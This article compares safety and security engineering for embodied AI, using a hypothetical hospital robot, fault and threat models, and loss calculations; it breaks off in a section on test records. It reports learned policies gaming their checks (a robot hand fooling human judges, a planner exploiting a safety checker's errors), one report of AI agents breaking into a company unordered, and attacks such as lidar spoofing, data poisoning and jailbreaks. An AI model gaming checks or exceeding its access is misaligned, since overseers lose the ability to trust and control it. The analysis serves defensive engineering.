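# Accidents and attacks in embodied AI: when safety and security need different threat models

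## What embodied AI is and how safety and security came to be separate

Embodied AI refers to robots, vehicles and drones in which a learned model perceives the surroundings, decides what to do and moves the machine. These machines can injure people by accident, because a part broke or the makers overlooked a situation, or in an attack, because someone intended the harm. Safety engineering developed to prevent accidents and security engineering to prevent attacks, and the two professions start from different assumptions about what can go wrong. How far one set of assumptions can cover both is still disputed, and the answer affects what a manufacturer has to test before a robot works near people.

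Robotics is a wider field than embodied AI. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts preprogrammed and remotely operated machines as robots, but uses "embodied AI" only for agents whose learned intelligence works through constant interaction with an environment. The term covers a self-driving taxi but not a welding arm that repeats a stored path.

### From camera image to movement

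An embodied AI system runs in a loop. Its sensors read the surroundings, its software identifies what is there and picks an action, and its motors carry the action out. The action changes the surroundings, so the next reading differs, and the loop repeats, often many times a second. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts the physical environment and the people in it as part of the system's basic architecture.

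Ma and colleagues recount that robots of the 1980s and 1990s handled sensing, deciding and acting in separate modules with handwritten rules. This limited what the robots could do but made their behaviour predictable enough to check. A vision-language-action model, or VLA, combines much of this chain in one learned system. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that requires both visual observations and natural-language instructions as inputs and directly generates the robot's control commands. This excludes systems in which a language model only picks from a list of skills the robot already has. The distinction matters for safety because an engineer can examine every skill on such a list before the robot leaves the factory. A VLA outputs the movement itself, and nobody can list all possible movements in advance.

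*MANGO* (2026), a paper on automated testing of VLAs, describes a single control step. At time t the model receives an observation oₜ = [I₁, …, Iₙ, ℓ, θ], where the I terms are camera images, ℓ is the instruction and θ is the state of the robot's own body, such as its joint positions. The model returns a chunk of h successive actions, aₜ to aₜ₊ₕ₋₁, and an ordinary control system works out the joint movements that carry them out. Chunks make motion smooth, but they can leave the robot acting on old images. One recent model, π0, generates up to 50 actions a second, according to Kawaharazuka and colleagues. If a chunk held 25 of these and the robot ran all of them before taking new images, it would act on the old ones for half a second, and at one metre per second it would travel half a metre in that time.

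RT-1, an early VLA, learned from 130,000 recorded episodes covering 700 tasks. Its successor, RT-2, started from a model that had already trained on internet images and text, and most later designs do the same. This pretraining helps a robot cope with unfamiliar surroundings, but it also carries over known weaknesses of language models, including their vulnerability to cleverly worded requests.

### A hospital robot and six definitions

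A hypothetical hospital robot carries medicines and samples between wards. It has wheels, one arm, a camera and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Nurses give it spoken instructions, and a VLA turns these and the sensor readings into movement. A limiter caps its speed at one metre per second, an emergency stop button halts the motors, and the manufacturer sends software updates over the network. Hospitals already use comparable robots. PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* describes robots from Relay Robotics that carry specimens, medications and equipment at a Florida hospital.

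One afternoon the robot rounds a corner and runs into a patient with a walking frame, who falls and breaks a hip.

The broken hip is the *harm*, which means injury to a person or damage to things people value. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions, whatever caused that state. Here the hazard came a moment earlier, when the robot was moving at full speed towards a patient it had not detected. The hazard would have existed even if the patient had stepped aside.

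Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues define a *fault* as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error" in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, the standard reference on these terms since 2004. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A loose lidar cable is a fault, the resulting blank patch in the robot's map of distances is an error, and the robot driving on when it should have braked is a failure. The cause is "adjudged" because somebody has to decide where to stop tracing back. An investigator could name the cable, the technician who fitted it or the manager who cut the inspection.

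A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker can use, such as an update program that installs any file without checking who sent it. Avižienis and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any internal fault that lets an external fault do damage. They compare an intruder to electrical interference that gets in through missing shielding.

Engineers cannot guard against everything, so they write a *fault model*, which states the faults and conditions they assume will occur, and how often. Wolf and Serpanos (2019) list simple examples from digital hardware, such as an output stuck permanently at 0 or 1, or a bit that flips for an instant. For the hospital robot, a fault model might assume that each wheel sensor dies about once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other. *Overview of Threats and Failure Models for Safety-Relevant Computer-Based Systems* (Torres-Pomales, 2015) calls such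 assumptions fault hypotheses, and a design relies on them being correct. *Critical System Properties* (Rushby, 1993) compares two arrangements of four redundant computers. One survives any single fault, even a unit that sends different answers to different partners, but not two units going dead. The other survives three dead units but no other kind of fault. Which arrangement is safer depends on which faults occur.

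A *threat model* is, broadly, a set of stated assumptions about what can cause harm. When the threat is an attacker, these assumptions cover the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and means. *Towards Robust and Secure Embodied AI* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2025) grades attackers by how much of the system they can see, from full access to its architecture and parameters down to only sending inputs and observing outputs. A threat model for the hospital robot might describe a visitor who wants to cause a collision and can speak to the robot and tape up printed signs, but has no network access.

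### One collision, many causes

The same collision can start at any stage of the loop, and at each stage chance or intent can start it.

| Stage | Accidental cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | A stray reflection corrupts the lidar's readings, so the patient goes undetected | Someone fires timed laser pulses at the lidar and erases the patient from its readings |
| Deciding | A nurse says "move quickly", and the model leaves too little room around people | Someone words an instruction so that the model ignores its training to keep clear of people |
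| Acting | A worn brake lengthens the stopping distance | An intruder on the network sends speed commands straight to the motors |
| Updates and training | A programming slip in an update disables the speed limiter | Someone slips doctored examples into the training data, and a certain sight later triggers a dangerous movement |

Each of the deliberate causes is plausible. Feng and colleagues describe how an attacker can use a light detector to synchronise with a lidar, then delay laser pulses to create false points or hide real obstacles. They also describe how a forged speed command can pass through a robot's internal messaging software and make the robot exceed its safe limits, and how a poisoned training example can cause a dangerous movement long afterwards. These examples are illustrations and do not show how often such attacks happen outside a laboratory. In *Safety in Embodied AI*,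 Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 500 papers and found attacks at every stage from perception to action. Much of that literature, though, concerns attacks on vision and language models without a physical body.

The best real parallel is a set of flaws in a hospital robot server, which attackers could exploit without tricking a learned model. CISA's *Aethon TUG Home Base Server*, an advisory that the US cybersecurity agency issued in April 2022, covers the server that controls TUG delivery robots. In every version before 24, anyone who could reach the server over the network could take control of the robots without logging in. Cynerio, the security firm that found the flaws, described them in its *JekyllBot 5 Vulnerability Report* (2022), and The Cyber Post quoted the firm's warning that attackers who controlled the robots could "crash them into people or objects". Aethon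 fixed the server, CISA knew of no public exploit, and the episode doesn't establish that anyone used the flaws to hurt a patient.

To someone in the corridor, every case in the table looks the same. Feng and colleagues make this point about lidar, where an attacker's laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same perception failure. But the repairs have little in common. A new brake pad can fix a faulty brake but won't keep an intruder off the network, which takes a measure such as a password on the server.

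### Why a body raises the stakes

A chatbot's user usually has a moment to notice a wrong answer, but a robot's mistake is a movement, which can injure someone and leaves very little time to intervene. Feng and colleagues regard physical actions as typically irreversible, so they list recovery after a failure as a requirement separate from robustness against failure. Systems without bodies can also cause irreversible harm, for example by leaking a patient's file.

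Errors can also grow as they pass around the loop. Feng and colleagues write that failures can "be amplified by physical dynamics before correction". If the robot misjudges its heading by two degrees at the start of a ten-metre corridor and nothing corrects the mistake, it ends up about 35 centimetres off its line, perhaps among the parked beds. From there, its camera captures the corridor at an angle that was rare in training, and the next estimate of position may well be worse.

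A feedback loop normally reduces errors by comparing where the machine is with where it should be and correcting the difference. This fails when the component that made the error also has to detect it. Ma and colleagues add that the stages rarely pass their uncertainty on to one another. If the vision system is unsure but reports that nobody is there, the planner treats the report as fact, and the robot drives on when it should slow down and look again. They also stress that the same command can have very different results in different physical states. An arm movement that pushes a curtain aside can knock over a patient on crutches, so checking a command without the scene is a weak test of whether it is safe. Their paper synthesizes other people's findings and gives good reason to think that errors can grow, but it doesn't show how often they do.

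### Machine failures and hostile opponents

Safety engineering developed around machines that break. Rushby traces fault tolerance, one of its main roots, to hardware, where components fail randomly because of their physics. Engineers can count random failures and plan around them. For example, three computers can run the same calculation and vote, so that two working ones override a broken one, provided that they fail independently or very nearly so. Another root, system safety engineering, starts from the hazards and works back to their possible causes.

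The profession's typical product is therefore a hazard analysis, which records the dangerous states a machine can enter, what could cause them and which safeguards are meant to prevent them. A fault tree, for example, starts with "robot hits patient" and branches down through the combinations of failures that could cause it. The profession also produces numerical targets for failure rates. *Dependability foundations*, a set of university lecture slides, cites a design target of 10⁻⁹ for avionics. On the usual reading, per hour of flight, that is one failure in about 114,000 years of continuous operation.

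Security engineering developed to counter opponents such as spies, thieves, vandals and corrupt insiders. It produces threat models and penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission and report how they got in. It also scores flaws by severity. CISA gave a score of 9.8 out of 10 to the TUG flaw that could give an attacker control of the robots. The score reflects a finding that someone could exploit the flaw over the network with little difficulty, no account and no help from a user. It doesn't estimate how often anyone will try, so it can't give a safety engineer the probability needed to enter the flaw in a fault tree.

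The two professions also built different kinds of systems. According to Rushby, security specialists developed kernelized systems, in which a small trusted core controls access to everything else, while the nuclear industry relied on protection systems, separate equipment that shuts down a reactor when readings go outside set limits. By the early 1990s, he observed, people were already building systems that needed several such properties at once, and the relationship between safety and security was "much debated".

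Since then the professions have moved towards each other. Avižienis and colleagues continue work that specialists in fault-tolerant computing began in 1980, and a 1992 book from the same effort added malicious faults to the classification. By their account, the dependability community realised that non-malicious faults were only part of the problem. Security specialists had concentrated on keeping information confidential, but came to give more weight to integrity (nobody alters the system without authority) and availability (it works when needed). Integrity and availability matter at least as much as confidentiality for a robot near patients.

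Language affects how sharp the division looks. Feng and colleagues note that Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, and that writers on robotics and AI often conflate the English terms too. Their own definition of safety covers both random faults and deliberate attacks, and is one of several competing definitions. But safety and security still need different methods, even when one word covers both. Whoever vouches for the hospital robot needs a failure rate for the brakes and a threat model for the update server.

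## Three ways to tell an accident from an attack

After the hospital collision, somebody has to decide whether to call it an accident or an attack. The manufacturer's engineers faced a similar question earlier, when they chose which causes to analyse and how. Writers on safety and security use three criteria to distinguish accidents from attacks: intent (whether somebody meant to cause the loss), direction (whether the system harms its surroundings or the surroundings harm the system), and adaptation (whether the cause changes in response to the defence). Bieder and Gould, in *The Coupling of Safety and Security*, find that scholars mainly use intent and direction. Adaptation tends to appear as part of the description of an attacker.

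The three criteria agree on simple cases. A worn brake is a source of accidents because it has no motive, it endangers the people around the robot, and it doesn't wear faster when the hospital installs an alarm. An intruder who breaks into the robot's network to hurt a patient, and tries another route whenever one is blocked, is an attacker by all three criteria.

### Five borderline cases

In 2017, researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, shone light into a commercial lidar and stopped it from detecting objects in the direction of the beam. A stray reflection from a polished bed rail can leave a similar gap in a lidar's data by chance.

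Workers tape over sensors to save time. Germany's accident insurers estimated in 2006 that workers had bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on metalworking machines, either permanently or occasionally. Some drivers similarly clip a weight to the steering wheel so that Tesla's Autopilot registers it as a hand. In 2018 the US road safety regulator told the seller of one such weight, the Autopilot Buddy, to stop selling it.

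In July 2023 a San Francisco activist group, Safe Street Rebel, put traffic cones on the bonnets of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis. The cars stopped and didn't move until someone took the cones off. The group wanted fewer robotaxis on the streets, and Waymo called the protest vandalism.

Children experiment on robots. A team led by Dražen Brščić reported in 2015 that children in a Japanese shopping centre persistently blocked its robot, and that some kicked or punched it. A curious child who gives the hospital robot odd commands to see what happens is doing a milder version of the same thing.

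The last case involves no one who means harm. A learned policy, the part of a robot's software that chooses its movements, can learn to exploit a flaw in its own simulator or safety check. In 2017, OpenAI researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object, with people judging its attempts on video. The hand moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the judges approved. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no person had ordered them to.

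### Intent

Most definitions distinguish accidents from attacks by intent. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) treats safety as protection from unintentional harm and security as protection from intentional harm. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) applies the same distinction to engineered systems in general, with safety requirements ruling out accidental "bad stuff" and security requirements ruling out what an attacker causes intentionally. For robots, the University of York's *1.4 Impact of security on safety* defines security by malicious causes and adds that these can also create hazards.

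Intent clearly separates the laser from the reflection, but it is harder to apply to people who mean the act but not the loss. The worker tapes over the sensor on purpose and hopes that nobody gets hurt. The taxonomy of Avižienis and colleagues classifies the tape as a deliberate, non-malicious fault, because it treats whether an act was deliberate separately from whether its aim was malicious. Under a plain two-way definition, which has no such category, the resulting injury would count as an accident.

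The cone protesters are even harder to classify, because whether they intended the loss depends on which loss is meant. They meant to stop the taxi from moving. They presumably didn't mean to injure anyone, but a stationary taxi might block an ambulance.

Motives are also hard to establish afterwards. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a grey area in which casual users feed a system adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. Its example is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users got to post offensive messages in 2016. Microsoft called the episode a coordinated attack at the time. Both descriptions may be right about different users, but we couldn't tell those users apart from a log of what they typed. Likewise, the child's odd commands to the hospital robot could match a saboteur's word for word.

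Blame and law still depend on intent. It separates a crime from a mishap, and the hospital needs to know it to decide whether to discipline the worker, call the police or talk to the child's parents. The learned policy has no motive, so under this criterion its case counts as an accident, and the question of blame moves to whoever trained and approved the policy. Intent is less useful to an engineer at the design stage, because there is not yet a person whose motive can be judged.

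### Direction and the SEMA framework

An Imperial College London blog post on connected devices distinguishes safety from security by the direction of harm. It argues that defining safety by accidents and security by malicious actors misses essential aspects of both. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal for Chinese engineering terms, takes the same criterion from Bloomfield and Rushby: safety is about harm the system does to its environment, and security is about harm the environment does to the system. *Simulation-based Unified Risk Assessment for Safety and Security* (2017) credits Axelrod with a more cautious version, based on who is "typically acting on whom".

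"Typically" is a sensible hedge, because many incidents involve harm in both directions. When a laser blinds a robot's lidar, the surroundings harm the robot, which then harms its surroundings if it hits a patient. Feng and colleagues therefore count lidar spoofing as both a security incident and a safety incident. Qi and colleagues split the chain where the direction changes, treating the initial compromise as a security failure and the later injury as a safety failure. But a stray reflection starts the same chain, so the direction of harm alone can't distinguish an accident from an attack.

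Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010) combine direction with intent in *The SEMA referential framework*. They reviewed existing definitions of safety and security, which varied considerably by context, and built a grid that makes each usage explicit. SEMA stands for System vs. Environment and Malicious vs. Accidental, according to *Recommendations for Security and Safety Co-engineering* (2016), a review of the field by the European research project MERgE. When they applied SEMA to definitions from power grids, nuclear power and telecommunications, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet found inconsistencies and overlaps.

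The full grid also allows for a system that harms itself, which makes three directions and two kinds of cause. Each of the six cells has a name for the quality that a system needs there. With the hospital robot filled in, it looks like this:

| | Accidental | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings harm the robot | Robustness: a reflection from a bed rail blanks out part of the lidar's view | Defence: a visitor blinds the lidar with a laser |
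| Robot harms itself | Reliability: a motor overheats and burns through the robot's wiring | Self-protection: malicious code already inside the robot wipes its control software |
| Robot harms its surroundings | Containment ability: the robot hits a patient it failed to detect | Safeguards: an intruder steers the robot into a patient |

The grid is a good checklist because a team that has worked only on reliability and containment can see that four cells are empty. It is less useful for classifying incidents, since one incident can pass through several cells. The laser attack begins under defence. It ends under safeguards if the visitor wanted a collision, or under containment if he only wanted to annoy the hospital, although the robot makes the same movements either way.

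The answer also depends on what counts as part of the system. If the system includes the people around the robot, as it does for Ma and colleagues, nearly every injury moves to the middle row. The worker with the tape is a smaller example. A trained operator is arguably part of the system, which makes the tape a case of the system harming itself, while a passing contractor with the same tape would count as part of the surroundings. Anyone using the grid has to define the system's boundary first and write it down.

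Direction is most useful for deciding what to protect. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* lists hazards and accident scenarios as the objects of analysis for safety, and assets, vulnerabilities and attack surfaces for security. Suppose an intruder switches off the hospital robot's speed limiter while the corridor is empty and switches it back on before anyone enters. Nobody was in danger, so an analyst who looks only at harm to the surroundings has little to report, but one who treats the limiter as an asset has found a serious failure.

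Qi and colleagues make a parallel argument about jailbreaks, inputs crafted to make a model carry out a request it was trained to refuse. Critics point out that a jailbroken chatbot's advice on bomb-making is naive and impractical. Security researchers reply that the guardrail is itself a critical property, and that studying how it breaks prepares defenders for more capable models, where a broken guardrail will do more harm.

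### Adaptation

Mühlberg (2022), in *Sustaining Security and Safety in ICT*, describes safety as control over recognised hazards, mostly environmental conditions and human error, which designers expect to stay within certain parameters. He says security differs because it involves an intelligent and purposefully malicious adversary who can act outside the limits the designers considered. This combines intelligence and malice, but a person can be intelligent without being malicious, like the worker with the tape, or malicious without adapting, like a vandal who throws the same stone at every robot he meets.

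A sharper definition leaves motives out. A cause c does not adapt if it turns up equally often whatever defence d the engineer installs:

P(c | d) = P(c) for every d.

The defence may well stop c from doing damage, but it doesn't change how often c occurs. If the manufacturer fits a filter over the lidar, bed rails keep reflecting as often as before, and the filter brings a lasting improvement. A visitor with a laser who learns about the filter may attack the camera instead, and then the improvement is smaller than the tests suggested. Qi and colleagues draw a similar contrast between accidental risks, which stay relatively stable once engineers have identified them, and adversaries' strategies, which keep changing.

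By this definition, the worker adapts. If the manufacturer recesses the sensor so that tape won't hold, a worker in a hurry may use putty instead. The cone protesters could also adapt, for instance by using a blanket if Waymo taught its cars to ignore cones. A child adapts in a sense, by repeating whatever made the robot react.

The learned policy adapts too, for as long as training continues, but without intent. During training, the policy tries out movements, a simulator or a judge scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring movements more likely. If a flaw in the simulator gives a high score to a useless or dangerous movement, the algorithm reinforces that movement too. After the developers repair the flaw, the policy may well learn to exploit another when training resumes. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiments, simulated seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it over their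 opponents' walls. The researchers hadn't planned for this, but the simulated physics let the seekers push themselves along while standing on the box.

The same process can undermine a safety check on a robot. Suppose a learned checker wrongly approves one dangerous route in 10,000, with errors that fall at random. If a planner proposes a single dangerous route by mistake, the checker will almost certainly reject it. But suppose the planner generates 10,000 dangerous shortcuts, all faster than any safe route, and picks the fastest route that the checker approves. The chance that at least one dangerous shortcut gets through is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 63%, and if one does, the planner takes it. The search for speed selects for the checker's errors, as an attacker would, even though the checker's error rate hasn't changed.

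### Where the criteria disagree

| Case | Did someone mean the loss? | Which way does the harm run? | Does the cause respond to the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stray reflection blinds lidar | No | Into the robot, then out to the patient | No |
| Laser blinds lidar | Yes | Into the robot, then out to the patient | Usually |
| Worker tapes over sensor | No, though the act was deliberate | Within the system if the worker belongs to it, then out | Yes |
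| Protesters put cones on robotaxis | The stoppage, yes; an injury, presumably not | Into the car, then out to the traffic | Yes |
| Child tries odd commands | No | Into the robot, then perhaps out | A little |
| Learned policy exploits a flaw | No | Within the system, then perhaps out | Yes, during training |

The difference between intent and adaptation is clearest in the cases of the worker and the policy. Both are accidents by intent, but they resemble attacks in that a safeguard that worked yesterday may stop working because the worker or the policy has found a way around it. A safety engineer who treats these cases like worn brakes will estimate a failure rate, but that rate will change as the worker or the policy adapts.

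### Does adaptation matter most to the engineer?

The table suggests that engineers should choose their method of analysis by whether the cause adapts to the defence. If it doesn't, they can count how often it occurs and design for that frequency. If it does, they need to look for the worst that could happen. Several kinds of case cast doubt on this claim.

Some attackers strike once and never adjust. In March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings airliner locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. Airlines had strengthened cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to keep hijackers out, and the co-pilot used his knowledge of the door to keep the captain out. He had only one attempt, so attack and defence had no chance to adapt to each other. Qi and colleagues observe that an attacker who controls a failure route may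 trigger it every time, even if chance would trigger it once in a million. The attacker has to know the route but doesn't need a second attempt.

The criterion still works if it covers any cause that something selected with the defence in view, whether before the incident or during it. It therefore also applies to a policy after training has ended. A robot with a frozen policy no longer adapts, but its training has already selected movements that exploit the simulator's flaws, so those flaws will turn up more often than chance would suggest.

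Other attackers select very little, and defences based on how often attacks happen can work quite well against them. Insurers price car theft from past claims, although every theft is intentional. Brščić's team built a statistical model of when children were likely to abuse the robot and had the robot move away in advance, which reduced this deliberate abuse in a real shopping centre. The method might not have kept working for long if the children had found out how the robot chose its escapes.

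Such frequencies can also become outdated quickly. In 2022, social media videos showed how to start certain Kia and Hyundai cars with a USB plug, and thefts of those models in the United States rose several-fold. Many of the thieves may have stolen only one car each. The population of thieves adapted as the method spread, so an engineer who asks whether any single attacker will adapt can miss the change.

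Accident rates aren't always stable either. A robot that moves to a new hospital encounters mirrors, uniforms and floor markings that weren't in its training data, so its old error rate may be a poor guide even though nobody is trying to make it fail. An attacker who adapts is enough reason to distrust past rates, but a change in the robot's surroundings can be a reason too.

The strongest objection is that goals matter to engineers too. The worker and the saboteur both look for ways round the sensor, but the worker wants to finish the shift on time. If the sensor causes fewer needless stops, he has no reason to tape it. Making the sensor more convenient won't remove the motive of a saboteur who wants to injure someone. So a designer who knows only that a cause adapts to a defence knows how to test that defence, but not whether a better design could remove the motive. Some safety engineers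 argue instead that design can ignore intent altogether.

Adaptation, in the wider sense that includes advance selection, remains the best single guide to choosing a method of analysis. Unlike motive or direction, it reliably shows an engineer when to stop using averages.

### Foreseeable misuse

Safety engineers have long had a category for people like the worker. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which sets out how to write safety into international standards, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the supplier did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". ISO 12100, the general standard for safe machinery, gives examples that closely match the cases here, such as taking the line of least resistance, pressure to keep a machine running, and the behaviour of children.

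The category depends on what the maker could predict, so nobody has to work out what the user intended. It also puts a duty on the maker, who can't just blame the worker for taping the sensor if every factory manager knows that workers do it. The usual remedies are to remove the reason for the misuse, make the misuse harder, and limit the harm when it happens anyway. Tesla used the second remedy in 2021, when it began using a camera inside the car to check whether drivers were watching the road, a check that a weight on the steering wheel doesn't defeat.

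What counts as foreseeable changes over time. Before July 2023, a robotaxi company could plausibly have said that it hadn't thought of people putting traffic cones on its cars' bonnets, but no company could say so after videos of this spread.

Predictability alone can't separate misuse from attack, though, because many attacks are predictable too. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality of road vehicles, addresses harm that occurs when nothing has broken. It covers foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use, which it calls feature abuse. On most readings, it would exclude the cone protest. The steering-wheel weight is less clear, because a driver who fits one is taking the line of least resistance, which designers should expect under the machinery standard, but is also deliberately defeating a safeguard, which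 the vehicle standard may exclude. A manufacturer that reads only the exclusion could fail to consider these weights, even though enough drivers use them to support a market.

The curious child fits the category well, since Guide 51 includes children among the users whose behaviour a supplier should predict. The learned policy doesn't fit, because the definition requires human behaviour and no human misused anything. The established term is "design fault", which correctly assigns blame. But ordinary tests for design faults sample typical situations, and optimisation drives a policy towards untypical ones. To find such a flaw before it emerges in training or planning, engineers have to search deliberately for movements that score well and do harm, much as a penetration tester searches for a way in.

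## Why chance and choice need different calculations

Anderson and Needham's *Programming Satan's Computer* contrasts two machines to explain why engineers need a different calculation when they stop relying on averages. Murphy's computer, named after the law that whatever can go wrong will, breaks by chance. An opponent controls Satan's computer and makes it give answers that are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment".

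Their subject was cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers establish whom they are talking to. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet one that Needham co-designed and published in 1978 had a flaw that nobody noticed for seventeen years. In this protocol, two parties, Alice and Bob, proved their identities by unlocking random numbers that nobody else could read. Gavin Lowe found in 1995 that a third party, Charlie, could impersonate Alice. Alice starts an honest conversation with Charlie, who passes her opening message on to Bob as though she had meant it for Bob. Bob answers with a random number that only Alice can unlock. Charlie forwards the answer to Alice, who unlocks the number and returns it to Charlie because she thinks it came from him. Charlie sends it to Bob, who concludes that he is talking to Alice. Putting the participants' names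 in the messages fixed the flaw.

A noisy line or a failing computer would almost never produce this sequence by accident. Years of trouble-free use could therefore show that the protocol coped with accidental faults, but they were no evidence that it could withstand a deliberate attack. A hospital robot may have to cope with both faults and attacks.

### Average loss and worst loss

Suppose that a robot can cause harm by n routes. Let dᵢ be the loss that route i can still cause after the manufacturer has spent its safety budget, and let pᵢ be the probability that an incident, when one happens, takes route i. If chance picks the route, the manufacturer should minimise the expected loss:

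p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + … + pₙdₙ

If an attacker sees the defences and picks the route, the manufacturer should minimise the largest remaining loss:

max(d₁, d₂, …, dₙ)

The probabilities drop out of the calculation because the attacker chooses the route with the greatest remaining loss. This largest loss is a special case of expected loss, with all the probability on one route. Qi and colleagues note that machine learning has the same two objectives. Ordinary training lowers a model's average error on a fixed set of examples, while adversarial training lowers its error on the most misleading versions of those examples that developers can construct.

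The hospital robot might cause harm in three ways. A bad update could remove its speed limit, with a loss of 100 on some common scale, its sensors could miss a patient, with a loss of 80, or it could misunderstand an instruction, with a loss of 60. Among accidents, 10% come from bad updates, 60% from missed patients and 30% from misunderstood instructions. The manufacturer has six units of budget, and each unit reduces the loss from one of the three by 10.

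| Plan | Units on update, sensors, instructions | Remaining losses | Expected loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 0, 0, 0 | 100, 80, 60 | 76 | 100 |
| Everything on the sensors | 0, 6, 0 | 100, 20, 60 | 40 | 100 |
| In proportion to each route's expected loss | 0.8, 3.8, 1.4 | 92, 42, 46 | 48 | 92 |
| Level the losses | 4, 2, 0 | 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 |

A unit spent on the sensors lowers the expected loss from accidents by 0.6 × 10 = 6, compared with 3 for the instructions and 1 for the update. A manufacturer who worries only about accidents therefore spends all six units on the sensors. An attacker who sees this sends a bad update and causes a loss of 100, the same as if the manufacturer had spent nothing. If the manufacturer instead divides the money so that an attack by any of the three routes causes the same loss, the attacker can cause a loss of only 60. But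 the expected loss from accidents is then also 60, compared with 40 when all the money goes on the sensors.

Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) solved the general problem of defending several sites with a limited budget in *Nature plays with dice*. The best policy against chance concentrates the money on the priority sites where it has the most effect, whereas the best policy against an opponent spreads it to lower the damage at the most vulnerable site or sites. Both policies differ from the common practice of proportional allocation, which is second best on both measures in the robot example.

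The advice to concentrate or spread spending assumes, as Golany and colleagues state, that effects are linear, so each unit of money does as much good as the one before. Suppose instead that each further unit on the same route does half as much, removing 10, then 5, then 2.5. Against accidents, the robot's maker should now put three units on the sensors, two on the instructions and one on the update. Against the attacker, it should put all six on the update, which only brings that route's loss down to about 80, level with the sensors. The maker now spreads its money against chance and concentrates it against the attacker. Under either assumption, each unit spent against chance goes where it saves most on average, while each unit spent against an attacker goes to whichever route currently has the largest loss.

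### Two sensors and one attacker

For a machine with backups, the probabilities in the expected loss depend heavily on whether the backups fail independently. Suppose the robot's camera and lidar each miss a person once in every 1,000 times someone is in the way. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If someone is in the way 200 times a day, that would happen about once in 14 years.

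Real sensors share weaknesses. Steam can obscure the view of both, and a failed power supply can switch both off. Safety engineers call this common-cause failure: one event defeats several safeguards that the design assumed would fail independently. A simple way to allow for it is to attribute a fixed share β of each sensor's misses to shared causes. If each sensor misses with probability q, the chance of a joint miss is

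βq + ((1 − β)q)²

With q = 0.001 and β = 5%, this comes to 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 5 in 100,000. At that rate, the robot has a joint miss about every hundred days instead of every 14 years. The 5% is only an illustration, but even at 1%, joint misses would be eleven times as frequent as if the sensors failed independently. A third sensor would barely help if the same causes affected it too, because it would reduce only the second term.

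Raising β doesn't account for an attack that blinds both sensors, even though the attack resembles other shared causes. β only divides up the misses that occur by chance, so even at β = 100% the formula gives one joint miss in 1,000 demands. During a successful attack, both sensors miss nearly every time. A safety engineer would have to add a separate term for the share of demands that occur during an attack, and no test of the sensors can measure that share.

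The one-in-a-million figure describes how often two sensors fail by coincidence, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who makes them fail on purpose. A visitor with the right equipment can cause a failure on his first afternoon that would take 14 years to happen by chance. Using two different kinds of sensor may still force him to bring more equipment, but how much more has to be measured in experiments on real sensors.

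### When every copy has the same flaw

Some fault-tolerant designs assume that a broken component can do anything, which would seem to cover attackers as well. The best-known approach is Byzantine fault tolerance, which strengthens voting among redundant computers so that the system still gives the right answer when a few of them send false results, even different ones to different partners. The name comes from a 1982 paper about Byzantine generals who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them are traitors. Rushby's four computers that survive any single fault are an example.

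To tolerate f faulty computers, the usual designs need at least 3f + 1 in total. Up to f of the n computers may stay silent, so the system has to decide after receiving n − f answers. But the silent computers may only be slow, in which case f of the answers received could still be false. The correct answers, at least n − 2f of them, must outnumber the false ones, so n must be greater than 3f. A system of four computers can therefore tolerate one faulty computer, and a system of seven can tolerate two.

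This guarantee holds whatever the faulty computers do, but only up to a limited number of them. Schneider (2007), in a draft textbook chapter on computer security, points out that this limit relies on computers failing independently. Computers in separate places with narrow links between them tend to do so. But an attack that works on one copy will probably work on the others, so simple replication adds protection against faults but not against attacks.

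Suppose each of four computers has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each year. There are six possible pairs, so if the failures are independent, the chance that at least two computers fail in a year is about 6 in a million. Now suppose all four run the same software, and an attacker who knows a flaw in it takes over one computer and repeats the attack on the other three. The chance of losing the whole system is then roughly the chance that somebody finds and uses such a flaw, so four copies are no safer than one. Extra copies also make secrets less safe, as Schneider notes, because each one is another place to steal them from.

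Voting among four copies of one VLA would be weaker still. If all four have the same weights and receive the same camera images, an attacker can mislead them all with one crafted sign on a wall, without breaking into a computer.

The remedy is to run different programs, written by different teams, on the four computers, so that the attacker probably has to find at least two flaws instead of one. But this multiplies the cost of development, and the programs may still share a mistake if the teams worked from the same specification or trained their models on the same data.

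### What a clean test record proves

The sensor and computer calculations both start from a failure rate for each part. Engineers often have to estimate that rate from tests in which nothing failed. If n independent trials produce no failure, they can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the *rule of three*. If the true rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, so p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

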